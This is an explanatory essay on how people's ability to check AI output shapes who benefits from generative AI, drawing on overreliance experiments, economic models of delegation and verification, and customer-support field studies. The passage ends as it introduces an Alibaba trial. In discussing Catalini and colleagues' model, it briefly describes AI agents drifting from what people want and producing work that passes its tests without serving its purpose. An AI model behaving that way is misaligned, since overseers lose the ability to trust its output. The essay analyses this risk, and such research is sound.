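# Does the ability to check AI output decide who benefits from it?

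## What it takes to check AI work

Employers, schools and governments have given people of very different ability access to generative AI systems, which produce text, code, images and advice on request. Economists have tried to measure who gains, with conflicting results. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) found that an AI assistant narrowed the gap between weaker and stronger customer-support agents. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis and colleagues, 2026) found that a similar tool widened the gap between weaker and stronger small-business owners in Kenya.

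One proposed explanation is that the two groups differed in how much checking they had to do themselves. AI output tends to look finished whether or not it is right, so someone has to check it. Verification capacity is how reliably, quickly and easily a person can notice and correct errors in AI output. If this explanation is right, people benefit from AI only to the extent that they, or someone acting for them, have this capacity.

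### A version that evidence could refute

Stated this loosely, the claim is compatible with any result. If weak workers gain, someone must have checked for them, or the output must have been good enough to need no checking. A testable version compares people who use the same AI for the same kind of task, would save about as much time with it, and fairly often get output with serious errors. It predicts that those who catch and correct the errors more reliably, or with less effort, gain more. It also predicts that good checkers lose most of their advantage if an expert, an organisation or a machine checks the output before it reaches the user (upstream verification). Evidence would count against the claim if it showed that poor checkers did just as well with error-prone AI, or that upstream verification removed the errors without narrowing the gap between good and poor checkers.

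The closest published claim to this one is in Dang and Nguyen (2026), *Verified, not generated*, a study of university students. They use "judgement burden" to mean the expertise and effort a learner needs to separate usable from unusable output. It depends on how much the quality of the output varies and on who checks it. They predicted that when a tutor checks AI study materials before release, the gains would be concentrated among the lowest-attaining students, and they said in advance that gains in the middle or at the top would disconfirm this. They also concede that extra study material might help weak students whoever checked it, so even if the prediction held, it would not show that checking caused the gains.

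Their reading of earlier work is harder to test. They attribute the levelling results either to the tool supplying know-how that the weaker users lacked or to the task being one that AI handles reliably. Neither explanation is about the user's ability to check AI output.

### The parts of verification capacity

To catch and correct a mistake, a person must know that a check is needed, detect the error, be able to fix it, and have the time and incentive to do so. People can have some of these without the others.

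Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 Americans in May 2025, and 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer about their own habits, 75% said they check at least some of the time, though people probably overstate how often they check. More tellingly, 11% said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they already know. This approach catches absurd answers but misses plausible errors, and it works worst for people who know little about the subject.

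A user can know that AI makes mistakes without knowing which answers to doubt. Every AI has a capability frontier, an uneven boundary between the tasks it does well and those it does badly, and users often cannot tell which side a task falls on, as Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) points out. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed experiments on how people handle false AI answers and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the remedies tried. Citing sources worked better, which they attribute to answers being easier to check. They also treat doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it as separate behaviors, since a person can doubt an answer and still use it, or check it and miss the error.

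Having an AI answer available can even remove people's doubt. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked people six hard questions about visual details in films, chosen because the AI used in the study almost always got them wrong. People could decline to answer any question. In the first of five experiments, people without AI declined 36% of the time, while those who could consult it declined 6% of the time. In a later experiment, access to AI cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from about 30 to 76. The experiments show that access to AI led people to answer when they would otherwise have admitted ignorance, but they don't measure how often AI misleads people in ordinary use (newer models correctly answered most of the questions the researchers tried on them).

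Detecting errors in AI work mostly takes knowledge of the subject. In a study of AI-assisted test-taking, *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025), experts were more likely than novices to recognise the assistant's fabrications and ignore them. But experts also miss many errors. *EduPanel* (2026) describes an AI system that rates teaching videos. Its developers planted wrong ratings among the right ones to see whether human experts would object. The experts detected 29% of the planted errors two points off and 55% of those four points off.

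How hard an error is to catch depends on its kind as well as its size. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports that both people and AI models find a missing premise harder to spot than a contradiction or a fabrication. As AI improves, the errors that remain may also be harder to catch. In *Variation in Verification* (2025), an AI model checked mathematics solutions written by other models. It rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one, whose mistakes were less often obvious. The experiment had no human checkers, but people are probably affected too.

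Spotting a flaw and fixing it are separate skills. *From Prompting to Verification* (2026) examines "vibe coding", in which people build software by telling an AI what they want. Coders at all levels of experience noticed problems in the generated code, but the experienced ones were better able to act on what they noticed. A beginner who sees that the program is broken may only be able to ask the AI to try again.

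Checking also takes time and incentive. People over-rely on AI when they accept output they should have rejected or corrected. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that this is often a choice, in which people weigh the effort of checking against what a right answer is worth to them. They had 731 people solve mazes with a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations of the AI's answers reduced over-reliance on hard mazes but not on easy ones, where following the explanation took about as much work as solving the maze. Over-reliance also fell when the researchers made the explanations easier to follow and when they paid more for correct answers.

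Paying people for accuracy helps only partly. When Marcoccia and colleagues paid ten cents for a right answer and took ten cents for a wrong one, people with AI consulted it a little less and got 17% right instead of 10%, still well short of people without it. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people reasoning tests and an AI secretly set to be right or wrong. Pay and immediate feedback made people much more likely to overrule the AI, as Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) recounts, but a faulty AI still lowered their accuracy. Incentives help people who could find the error with more effort, but do little for non-expert users, who lack the knowledge to do the task unaided and so often can't judge the result.

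### When checking is cheaper than doing

A sudoku takes perhaps half an hour to solve and a minute to check. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, by the AI researcher Jason Wei, lists tasks like this, along with some that are as hard or harder to check than to do. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes as much work as adding them. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence, but testing it would take years.

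Wei's most useful observation is that preparation can make checking easier. An answer key does this for a mathematics problem, and a good set of automated tests does it for code, because the user can run the tests and look for failures instead of reading the program line by line. Somebody competent has to write the tests, but after that even a novice can run them. The tests cover only what their author thought of. A layperson can confirm that a website loads and accepts photographs, but clicking around won't show that it has no security holes.

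Advice on business strategy is hard to check because there is no known correct answer to compare it with. Suppose an AI advises a shopkeeper to cut prices. The sales figures arrive weeks later and also reflect the weather and a rival's closing-down sale, and the shopkeeper never sees what would have happened at the old prices. Judging the advice beforehand takes roughly the same knowledge as giving it. Similarly, someone checking a diagnosis must know which other conditions fit the symptoms and which facts the patient left out. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) trace the cost of verification to these same sources, slow feedback and scarce expertise, and note that checking can become uneconomic even where it is technically possible.

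The form of AI output also affects how hard it is to check. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (Ma, 2026) breaks down the work of checking a scientific paper into finding the central claims, locating the evidence for each, recovering the unstated assumptions, and testing whether the evidence supports what the author says it does. Prose hides most of this structure, so every reader who wants to check the paper has to rebuild it. The same is true of a page of fluent advice from a chatbot.

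### A simple account of net gain

The economist Carl Benedikt Frey, in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (2026), describes a "verification tax": the net benefit of AI is the time it saves on a draft minus the time spent making sure the draft can be trusted. Since some errors get through anyway, a third term belongs in the sum:

net gain = T − C − p(1 − d)L

T is the value of the time saved. C is the checking cost, meaning the time, effort and expertise that go into establishing whether the output is right. The last term is the expected cost of missed errors: p is the chance that the output contains a serious error, d is the chance that the user catches and corrects it, and L is the loss if it slips through. (Strictly, L should count only the harm beyond what the user's own unaided mistakes would have caused.)

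Suppose Ruth and Daniel each run a small building firm and use the same AI assistant to draft cost estimates. Each draft saves two hours, and both value their time at $40 an hour. One draft in five contains a serious error, which costs $500 if it reaches the client. Ruth has priced jobs for twenty years and needs fifteen minutes to check a draft. Daniel is new to the trade and needs forty-five.

| Per estimate | Ruth | Daniel |
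| --- | --- | --- |
| Value of time saved | $80 | $80 |
| Checking cost | $10 | $30 |
| Share of serious errors caught | 90% | 30% |
| Expected cost of missed errors | $10 | $70 |
| Net gain | +$60 | −$20 |

Daniel's check costs $30 and prevents $30 of expected loss, so he would do no worse by skipping it. He would do better by not using the assistant at all, but he would need a fair idea of how many errors he misses to know that.

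Suppose the assistant improves, so that only one draft in twenty contains a serious error. Ruth's gain rises to $67.50. Daniel does best if he stops checking, which gives him a gain of $55. The gap between them shrinks from $80 to $12.50, although neither has become better at checking.

The formula also shows that the verification claim alone cannot explain levelling. If both users save the same time, the better checker always gains at least as much, so levelling has to come from differences in the time saved, T. If the draft had saved Daniel five hours instead of two, he would have gained $100 with the original error-prone assistant, more than Ruth, while still missing most of the errors. A levelling result therefore does not refute the claim unless the study can separate time saved from errors missed.

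T can also be smaller than people think. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), people predicted they would use AI on 20% of easy tasks but used it on 38%, and the researchers found no evidence that it saved them time or effort. In fuller economic models, such as *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), workers choose how much to delegate and how much to check.

### What a trial measures

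In a randomised trial, researchers randomly choose who gets access to the AI. With enough participants, the two groups start out alike on average, so a later difference in results is the effect of access. Researchers usually compare everyone they offered the tool with everyone they did not, whether or not people used it. This intention-to-treat estimate keeps the groups comparable, but it combines the effects of using the tool, checking its output and acting on it. Some studies do not randomise access. Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied a staggered rollout and compared agents who already had the assistant with agents still waiting for it.

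An average near zero can hide a gain for one group and a loss for another. A heterogeneous treatment effect is an effect of access that differs between groups, and researchers look for one by fitting an equation such as

Y = β₀ + β₁A + β₂S + β₃(A × S)

where Y is the outcome, A is 1 for people with access and 0 for the rest, and S is how well each person did the work beforehand (baseline performance). A negative β₃ means that AI levels and a positive one that it widens. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) applies a version of this, without a lottery, to a tool that drafts cover letters. The tool made letters fit the job advertisement better, but for workers one standard deviation above average in earlier writing ability the effect was smaller by 54% of its average size.

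The lottery assigns access but not skill, which limits what β₃ can reveal. People with high baseline performance may also have more money, more experience or better-paying customers, and any of these could change what AI does for them. Doing a job well is also different from judging someone else's attempt at it, though the two abilities surely overlap. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) cites evidence that workers with more experience in a field judge algorithmic output more accurately, but it models the ability to evaluate AI output separately from skill. Shaw and Nave's findings support that separation. People who trusted AI more, and people who took less pleasure in effortful thinking, were more likely to adopt its answers uncritically, and a record of past sales or exam marks captures neither trait well. Baseline performance is a stand-in for verification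 capacity. Researchers could measure that capacity directly by planting errors and counting how many each person catches, but few field studies have done so.

### Rival explanations

Weak users may have more room to improve, since a competent draft helps a poor writer more than a good one. The tool may give novices knowledge their best colleagues already have, which is how Brookings interprets the support-agent result. The task may suit the AI so well that it makes few errors for anyone to catch. AI may also narrow the gap by disrupting the routines of strong workers, who lose time to suggestions they don't need.

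In the formula, room to improve and borrowed expertise raise T for weak users, a well-suited task lowers p for everyone, and disruption lowers T for strong users. All four effects can occur even when two people are equally good at checking.

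## Two economic models in which checking is the scarce resource

In the example of the two builders, Daniel spent forty-five minutes on checks that gained him nothing. Someone who knew the odds would choose differently, and economic models work out the results of such choices. *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, by Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, models one worker and one employer. *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, by Catalini, Hui and Wu, applies similar reasoning to a whole economy. In both models, reliable checking is scarce, and people sometimes skip checking because they gain by doing so.

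### A worker who decides whether to check

Huang and colleagues give the worker two decisions. One is delegation, d, the share of the work to hand to the AI. The other is checking effort, s, which runs from none (0) to as much as possible (1). Workers differ in two abilities. Checking reliability, α, determines how many of the AI's errors a worker finds for a given effort. Execution efficiency, β, determines how little effort the job takes by hand. The chance that a task comes out right is

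p = (1 − d)p_w + d·p_a + d(1 − p_a)φ(s)p_w

The letters d and p had different meanings in the builders' sum. Here p_w is the worker's success rate by hand, p_a is the AI's success rate, and φ(s) is the share of AI errors that the worker finds with effort s. The first term covers work the worker keeps instead of giving to the AI, and the second covers work the AI gets right. The third covers work the AI gets wrong, where the worker finds the error and redoes the work by hand with success rate p_w.

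In the paper's main example, workers succeed 75% of the time by hand and the AI succeeds 65%. Success is worth 8 to the worker and 14 to the employer, while failure costs them 6 and 12. Doing the job by hand costs the worker 5(1 − β) in effort, a check at full effort costs 1, and using the AI costs nothing. The employer bears 30% of the worker's effort costs and considers a worker qualified if the worker's output is worth at least 6.4 after those costs. Checking with effort s finds a share φ(s) = 1 − 1/(1 + 2αs) of the errors, so each extra unit of effort finds fewer new ones.

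Suppose Amir and Grace both have an efficiency of 0.5, so doing the job by hand costs each of them 2.5. Amir is a poor checker (α = 0.1) and Grace is a good one (α = 1). The table shows what each does when free to choose.

| | Either, by hand | Amir with AI | Grace with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best choice | – | Delegate everything, check nothing | Delegate everything, check with effort 0.68 |
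| Chance of success | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Value to the worker | 2.0 | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| Value to the employer | 6.75 | 4.9 | 8.5 |

Amir doesn't check because he would find only one error in six even at full effort. Delegating saves him 2.5 in effort, and he loses only 1.4 from the lower success rate. His employer loses 2.6 from the same drop and gets back 0.75 from the saved effort. Huang and colleagues call this rational over-delegation. Amir is better off with AI than without it, but his employer is worse off. Ordering him to check wouldn't solve the problem, because at full effort his success rate would reach 69% and his value to the employer 5.7, still less than if he worked by hand.

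The harm arises only if the worker and the employer have different stakes. If their stakes were the same, access to AI could never reduce a worker's value, because the worker could decline to use it. Self-employed people bear their own losses, so this mechanism can't explain why the weaker business owners in Kenya did worse with AI, unless they misjudged how good its advice was.

### Why behavior jumps

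For a given amount of checking, every task the worker hands over changes the worker's payoff by the same amount, so the worker should hand over everything if that amount is positive and nothing if it is negative. A small difference in ability can therefore move someone from working entirely by hand to delegating everything.

Lena is faster than Amir and Grace. Her efficiency is 0.8, so a job costs her only 1 by hand. She does everything herself until her checking reliability reaches about 0.35. Just above that, she delegates everything and puts in a checking effort of about 0.75. Her success rate falls from 75% to 74%, and her value to the employer falls from 7.2 to 7.0. Getting better at checking makes her slightly less valuable because it leads her to delegate before she checks well enough to make up for the AI's errors.

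The all-or-nothing choice is partly due to the model's simplicity. When Huang and colleagues add a cost that rises with the share delegated, workers near the boundary hand over part of their work. Over-delegation becomes more gradual but does not disappear.

The model can also produce levelling. A very slow worker, with an efficiency of 0.1, is worth 6.15 by hand, which is below the employer's standard. If this worker checks as well as Grace, AI raises that value to about 8.0, a slightly larger gain than Grace's because the slow worker saves more effort. So AI narrows the gaps in value that come from speed and widens those that come from checking ability. A field study that ranks people by baseline performance could find either pattern, depending on whether the fast workers are also the good checkers. The example assumes that everyone is equally accurate by hand, so it leaves out the levelling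 that occurs when novices have more room to improve than experts.

### Stronger AI and rewards for checking

Suppose the AI's success rate rises from 65% to 70%, and Lena can find almost no errors. Working by hand is worth 3.5 to her. The improvement raises the value of unchecked delegation from 3.1 to 3.8, so she switches to it. Her success rate falls from 75% to 70%, and her value to the employer falls from 7.2, comfortably above the employer's standard, to 6.2, which is below it.

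The employer is worse off only while the AI's success rate is between about 68%, where Lena starts delegating, and about 74%. Above that, her delegation benefits the employer too. Amir was already delegating everything, so his value rises as soon as the AI improves, from 4.9 to 6.2. Stronger AI hurts the employer when workers are fast but check badly, and the AI is good enough that they delegate to it but still somewhat worse than they are. If AI improves quickly at a task, it may not stay in that range for long.

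An employer who can observe checking could pay for it. Huang and colleagues try a reward of 0.2 for full checking effort, with less for partial effort, and find that more workers check and fewer do harm. The reward doesn't make Amir check more, because his checking ability is too low. Each unit of effort costs him 1 and brings back at most 0.56, so an extra 0.2 still leaves him with a loss. With the reward, a worker who is as fast as Amir but has a checking reliability of 0.2 triples their effort from about 0.15 to 0.46. After paying the reward, the employer's value from this worker rises from 5.2 to 5.7, still below the standard.

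The reward can also leave the employer worse off. With a checking reliability of 0.3, Lena would work by hand without the reward. The reward leads her to delegate and check instead, and her value to the employer falls from 7.2 to 6.9. A bonus for correct results can fail too. If the employer gives the worker 1 unit of its benefit from each success, Amir still delegates without checking, so the employer gains nothing from the bonus.

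Improving Amir's checking would do more. He would meet the employer's standard once his reliability reached about 0.32, and at about 0.37 he would be worth more working with AI than by hand. Huang and colleagues find that raising checking reliability is usually a cheaper way to meet the standard than raising speed. That comparison assumes that a point of α costs as much to acquire as a point of β, but the two have no common scale.

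### How well the worker model holds up

Huang and colleagues chose their numbers to make these effects visible. Their example proves that sensible people can do worse work with AI when they check poorly, but it isn't evidence of how often this happens.

The assumption that the AI is less accurate than the worker also matters. If the AI were right 85% of the time, Amir's success rate would rise by ten points without any checking. In a variant where tasks differ in difficulty, the AI still never beats the worker, and both get steadily worse as tasks get harder. The worker also knows how hard each task is before deciding what to do. This variant leaves out much of what makes checking difficult, because it has no tasks that are easy for the worker but hard for the AI, or the reverse.

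The basic model assumes that the worker knows the AI's success rate exactly. Huang and colleagues then drop this assumption and let workers believe the rate is 70% when it is really 65%. If Lena checks badly and makes that mistake, she delegates, her success rate drops to 65%, and her value to the employer drops from 7.2 to 4.9, which is lower than when the AI really had improved to 70%. Underrating the AI leads more people to work by hand. Weak checkers may then do better work than if they had overrated the AI, which protects their employers, but some good checkers miss out on gains.

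The model assumes an oddly passive employer, who judges workers only by results and can't see how they got them. An employer who realised what Amir was doing could forbid him to use AI and recover the 6.75. The model fits best where managers can't tell how staff produced their work, or where errors surface too late to trace to anyone.

Checkers in the model never reject a correct answer, but real ones do. So when Huang and colleagues tried to fit the model to data on clinicians reading chest X-rays, they excluded the cases in which the clinician had overruled a correct AI, about 5% of them. They also excluded cases that the clinician read unusually slowly or quickly, which left 38 cases for the one clinician they used as an example. They counted a reading as a success only if it matched expert labels on all 14 conditions. The clinician succeeded in 17 cases alone and 15 with AI, while the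 AI alone succeeded in 14.

From these figures they inferred that the clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors, and that working by hand was this clinician's best choice. The 9% rests on a difference of one case. The time saving is also uncertain, because the clinician took longer with AI and a saving appears only after they subtract an estimate of the time spent on the interface and data entry. They describe the exercise as a way of turning data into the model's quantities "rather than an empirical validation of the model's causal claims", and it shouldn't count as evidence for the theory.

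### An economy with too few checkers

Catalini, Hui and Wu start with two costs. The first, the cost to automate, is the cost of having an AI agent, a program that acts with little supervision, do a task. They rank all tasks from the easiest to the hardest to automate, and calculate this cost by dividing a task's difficulty by a quantity that combines computing power and accumulated knowledge. Firms automate a task when the cost is below the human wage. If agents can undercut people on 40% of tasks, doubling the divisor raises the share to 80%.

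The cost to verify a task equals the human checker's wage times the time it takes to learn whether the result is good, divided by the checker's experience. A compiler reports an error in milliseconds, but a venture capital investment may take years to prove good or bad. Checking is affordable if it costs less than the firm is willing to spend on it. Computing power doesn't appear in the formula, so as computing gets cheaper, more tasks become cheap to automate while remaining too expensive to check. Catalini and colleagues call this set of tasks the "runaway risk zone".

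Automation may also reduce the supply of checkers. In the model, people gain experience through hands-on work or deliberate practice, and lose it at a steady rate. If automation halves the hands-on work and nothing replaces it, experience eventually halves too, and checking becomes twice as expensive. Catalini calls this the "missing junior loop", and told Murray that "the ladder is breaking" (*Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*). As evidence, Catalini's paper cites a 16% relative fall in employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI. That suggests fewer people are starting out in those jobs, but it doesn't show that those who do will become worse checkers.

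Experienced workers face a different problem, which Catalini and colleagues call the "codifier's curse". An expert's corrections to an AI can become training data that helps a later AI work without the expert. An expert who refuses to help loses the fee, and a competitor supplies the data anyway.

Firms still have to decide whether to pay for checking. Suppose a firm's agents draft contracts, and a proper review costs $30 per contract and prevents an average of $100 in harm. If only $20 of that harm would fall on the firm and the rest on its customers, the firm saves money by skipping the review. Amir was in the same position, because he saved effort while his employer bore most of the harm from his errors. Checking also has benefits that the firm can't charge for, because the methods and records it develops make checking easier for others.

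Catalini and colleagues expect firms to pay for expert checking where failure is expensive for them, as in health care and finance, and to skip it where harm is delayed or spread thinly over many people. A customer who can't judge AI output would be fairly safe in the first kind of market but not in the second, even if both used the same AI. They also expect the best checkers to end up at a few large firms that can afford to insure AI work, which would give those firms much of the profit.

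In the model, the waste from unchecked work across the whole economy is (1 − τ)(1 − v)L, where L is the amount of agent labor, v is the share that people can afford to check, and τ is how closely the agents follow what people want, on a scale from 0 to 1. With 1,000 hours of agent labor, 60% of it checked and τ at 0.9, the waste is 40 hours. It grows if firms use more agents, check a smaller share of the work, or let the agents drift from what people want.

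Catalini and colleagues describe two possible outcomes. In the "hollow economy", measured output soars while agents use up computing power and capital on work that passes its tests without serving its purpose. In the "augmented economy", the capacity to check grows along with the use of agents, through simulated practice for people who would once have learned on the job, better monitoring tools, and laws that make firms pay for the harm they cause.

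### Derivations and assumptions

Early readers disagreed about the paper. In his AI research newsletter, Jack Clark called it a "fun paper" (*Import AI 447*, 2026). The magazine Farsight, introducing an interview with Catalini, wrote that it "fails its titular promise of simplicity" but praised its clarity about the problems of AI at scale. The harshest criticism came from the blog Thinking A.I.des, in a post called *Theory Slop*, a title taken from a remark it credits to Clark. The blogger argues that the paper, at 113 pages, is a "negative proof of concept for its own thesis". This criticism has some force because Catalini and colleagues thank four chatbots for help with the manuscript and say that they did the verification themselves.

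The paper remains a working paper, and its claims have different kinds of support.

| Claim | Basis |
| --- | --- |
| With enough computing power, agents undercut wages on every task | Follows from dividing the cost to automate by computing power |
| Affordable checking fails to keep up | Depends on reliable checking getting no cheaper as computing does |
| Less junior work makes later checking more expensive | Follows if nothing replaces the lost practice and wages stay fixed |
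| Agents drift from their purpose without oversight | Follows from an assumed law of drift |
| AI checkers make the drift worse | Assumed |
| Firms that escape liability check too little | Follows from firms seeking profit |
| The economy can tip into the hollow state | Sketched, with a full treatment promised for a later version |

Most of the pessimism depends on whether AI can check AI. Catalini and colleagues include AI checkers, which get cheaper as computing does and would otherwise let checking keep up. But they assume that these checkers share the blind spots of the AI they check, so that drift speeds up by a large factor. Some overlap is likely, but the outcome depends heavily on how much. Suppose an AI gets 10% of its tasks wrong. A checker that independently misses one error in five would let through errors on 2% of tasks, while a checker with exactly the same blind spots would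 let through all 10%. The worry is reasonable, given the AI checker that missed most of a stronger model's wrong mathematics solutions, but that result doesn't show how large the factor should be.

Checking is also scarce partly by definition. Once a machine can do a check, such as an automated software test, Catalini and colleagues reclassify it as ordinary execution. "Verification" then means whatever checking machines can't yet do, so it will always need people. The model leaves open the empirical question of how much of the economy resembles a mathematical proof, their example of easy checking, and how much resembles a venture capital investment.

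In the worker model, Amir's unchecked output was right 65% of the time, but in the economy-wide model, unchecked agent work adds nothing to productive capacity, however accurate it is. Human work counts in full without any checking, yet it can be just as hard to check. A company may wait years to learn whether a consultant's strategic advice was good. The fair comparison is between unchecked AI and unchecked people. As AI gets more accurate, it becomes harder to defend treating its unchecked work as worthless.

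Wages cause another difficulty. The core model holds them fixed, so more experience makes checking cheaper. In a later section, wages rise faster than experience, so more experience makes checking more expensive. If a checker with four times the experience needs a quarter of the time but costs eight times as much per hour, each check costs twice as much. By that formula, a less experienced workforce would check more cheaply, which is the opposite of the effect in the missing junior loop. Catalini and colleagues may have had in mind both the pay of top experts today and the total supply of expertise in future, but they use one symbol for both. The core model also leaves out the possibility that if good checkers became rare and well paid, more people would presumably train to become checkers.

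The argument about liability doesn't depend on these disputed assumptions. Firms that bear only part of the harm they cause will tend to spend too little on preventing it, whatever happens to the cost of computing. But not every failure of automation fits that pattern. One of the paper's warning examples is Zillow Offers, a house-buying business that collapsed in 2021 after its pricing model overvalued homes. Zillow bore the losses itself, so it already had good reason to check.

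## Customer support agents at a software firm and at Alibaba

In the worker model, Amir's employer lost out because he passed on errors that nobody else caught. When a support agent sends a customer a bad suggestion over chat, however, the customer often notices within minutes. In large field studies at an American software firm and at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, AI assistance helped the weakest agents most, while the best agents gained little and the quality of their work fell somewhat.

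### An assistant trained on the best agents' chats

Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied agents who answer questions for a Fortune 500 company that sells business software to small firms in the United States. Nearly nine in ten work abroad, mostly in the Philippines. A chat lasts about 40 minutes, and the agent spends much of that time working out what is wrong. Good agents ask more questions before proposing a fix, which takes longer at first but keeps them from solving the wrong problem.

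The assistant followed each chat and suggested replies to the agent, along with links to the company's technical documents. It ran on GPT-3, a language model from 2020 that is far weaker than current ones. Its developer had trained it further on past support chats, labelled by whether the agent solved the problem and how long that took, and gave extra weight to chats by top-performing agents. Only the agent saw the suggestions, and could send, edit or ignore them. If the assistant had too little training data on a topic, it offered nothing. Even when it was working normally, it made no suggestions in 30% to 40% of chats.

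The company gave agents the assistant at different times, mostly between autumn 2020 and early 2021. Each agent first had to attend a three-hour online session, and only two people ran these sessions. Managers also sent members of the same team to different sessions so that customers wouldn't face long waits. In October 2020 about 5% of a typical team had the assistant, and by January about 70% did.

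Brynjolfsson and colleagues used these delays to estimate the assistant's effect, with an equation of the form

y = α + δ + γX + βAI

where y is the number of problems an agent resolves per hour in a given month, α is that agent's usual level, δ is whatever affected everyone that month, X is the agent's time in the job, and AI is 1 once the agent has the assistant. The effect, β, is the change in an agent's results after the assistant arrives, beyond the change among agents without it. The data cover 5,172 agents and 3 million chats, including 1.2 million by the 1,636 agents who got the assistant.

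Agents with the assistant resolved 0.30 more problems per hour, a 15% gain over an average of about two. Their chats were 8.5% shorter, and they handled more chats at once. The share of problems they solved rose 1.3 percentage points from 82%, an increase that could be due to chance, and customer satisfaction scores barely changed.

The main weakness is that managers decided who got the assistant and when, rather than assigning it at random. Agents who eventually got it were already resolving more problems than those who never did, 2.0 per hour against 1.7. The equation removes lasting differences like this, but not the bias that would arise if managers picked people who were about to improve. As a check, Brynjolfsson and colleagues replaced each agent's start date with the date the agent's team began, which a manager's view of one person is less likely to affect. The estimated gain rose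 to 0.55 problems per hour. A small pilot in which the company chose agents at random also suggests a gain. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues could identify only the 22 agents who got the assistant in the pilot, so they compared those agents with everyone else instead of with the pilot's control group.

The researchers ranked agents on speed, problems solved and customer satisfaction over three months. The bottom fifth went on to resolve 36% more problems per hour with the assistant, while the top fifth showed no significant change. Agents in their first month resolved about 0.7 more problems per hour with the assistant, but those with more than a year in the job showed no gain. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who worked without it.

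Luck is unlikely to explain the gains. An agent who has just had a few bad months will probably do better in the next few, with or without AI, and an agent who has just had good ones will probably do worse. Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked for this pattern and found instead that strong and weak agents alike resolved more problems per hour.

### How the weaker agents improved

Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the assistant passed on the habits of the best agents. It suggested solutions and phrasing that weaker agents didn't know and the best agents already used.

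The wording of the chats fits this account. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical in meaning, the chats of the strongest and weakest agents scored 0.55 without the assistant and 0.61 with it. That change is bigger than it looks, because even the same agent's chats scored only about 0.67 when compared from one month to the next. Weaker agents also changed their wording more than stronger agents did. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive, since an agent's wording also depends on what customers ask.

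The assistant also shortened chats most on moderately rare topics, by about 14%, compared with 10% on the most common topics and 11% on the rarest. Even novices know how to handle common problems such as password resets, and the assistant had few examples of the rarest problems to learn from. Among equally rare topics, it saved more time on those the individual agent had seldom handled.

Researchers used outages of the assistant to test whether agents had learned from it or were just copying its suggestions. When an outage came about a month after agents had started using the assistant, they worked at close to their old speed. After three months of use, they handled chats faster during outages than they had before they got the assistant. The improvement appeared among agents who had followed suggestions closely from the start, but not among those who had mostly ignored them. The estimates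 are imprecise because outages were rare. They also cover only the length of chats, so they don't show whether agents solved more problems on their own.

On average, agents followed 38% of suggestions. Productivity rose by about 10% among the fifth of agents who followed the fewest in their first month and by close to 25% among the fifth who followed the most. Following suggestions may not have caused the larger gain, because agents who benefited more had more reason to follow them. But if the suggestions had often been harmful and agents couldn't tell, those who followed the most would probably have done worst.

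It is less clear how much the top agents' chats contributed. The company used only one assistant, so nobody can compare it with a version of GPT-3 not trained on those chats. Some of the benefit may have come from GPT-3's fluent English. Agents' English improved after they got the assistant, more so in the Philippines than in the United States. Anyone who wants to help novices by building expertise into a tool would need to know how much that expertise adds.

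### What a novice still had to check

A novice using the assistant had to decide whether a short suggestion fitted what the customer had just said, but the customer did much of the checking. For example, if a customer can't log in, the assistant might suggest asking whether caps lock is on. The agent doesn't need to know whether that is the cause, because the customer can look at the keyboard, which neither the agent nor the assistant can see. If the guess is wrong, they each lose a minute.

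Agents also had a reason to care whether the fix worked, because their bonuses depended on measures such as chats per hour and the share of problems solved. Managers estimated that these bonuses made up 20% to 40% of a typical agent's pay.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the tone of customers' messages improved by half a standard deviation and that requests to speak to a manager fell by almost a quarter. These results suggest that customers had confidence in the agents, but they don't show that the agents' answers were right. A customer can tell whether the login works, but probably can't tell whether the agent has explained a payroll tax rule correctly. Payroll, tax and account questions made up half of all chats. If an agent gave a wrong answer about tax, the company might count the problem as solved, and the customer might not discover the mistake for months.

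The developer had also reduced agents' need to check suggestions. Training the model on successful chats probably made errors rarer, and withholding suggestions on unfamiliar topics removed some of the cases where errors were most likely. This was weaker than full upstream verification because no expert read each reply before the agent saw it. The study doesn't report how many suggestions were wrong or how many of the wrong ones agents caught, so it can't show whether the weak agents were poor checkers.

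With the assistant, the top fifth of agents solved a slightly smaller share of problems and got slightly lower satisfaction scores. Yet they increased their use of its suggestions over time as quickly as weaker agents did. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the suggestions distracted these agents or tempted them to accept an adequate reply rather than make the effort to write a better one. If they were tempted, some of the people best able to judge the suggestions relied on them too much because doing better wasn't worth the effort. The decline might also be partly luck wearing off, because the check for that covered problems resolved per hour but not quality.

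### A randomised trial at Alibaba

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports on 5,940 agents who handle after-sales chats on Taobao, Alibaba's main shopping site. All had been in the job for less than a year, and the average was about four months. For four weeks in early 2024, 2,895 agents chosen at random had the assistant, and the other 3,045 worked without it.

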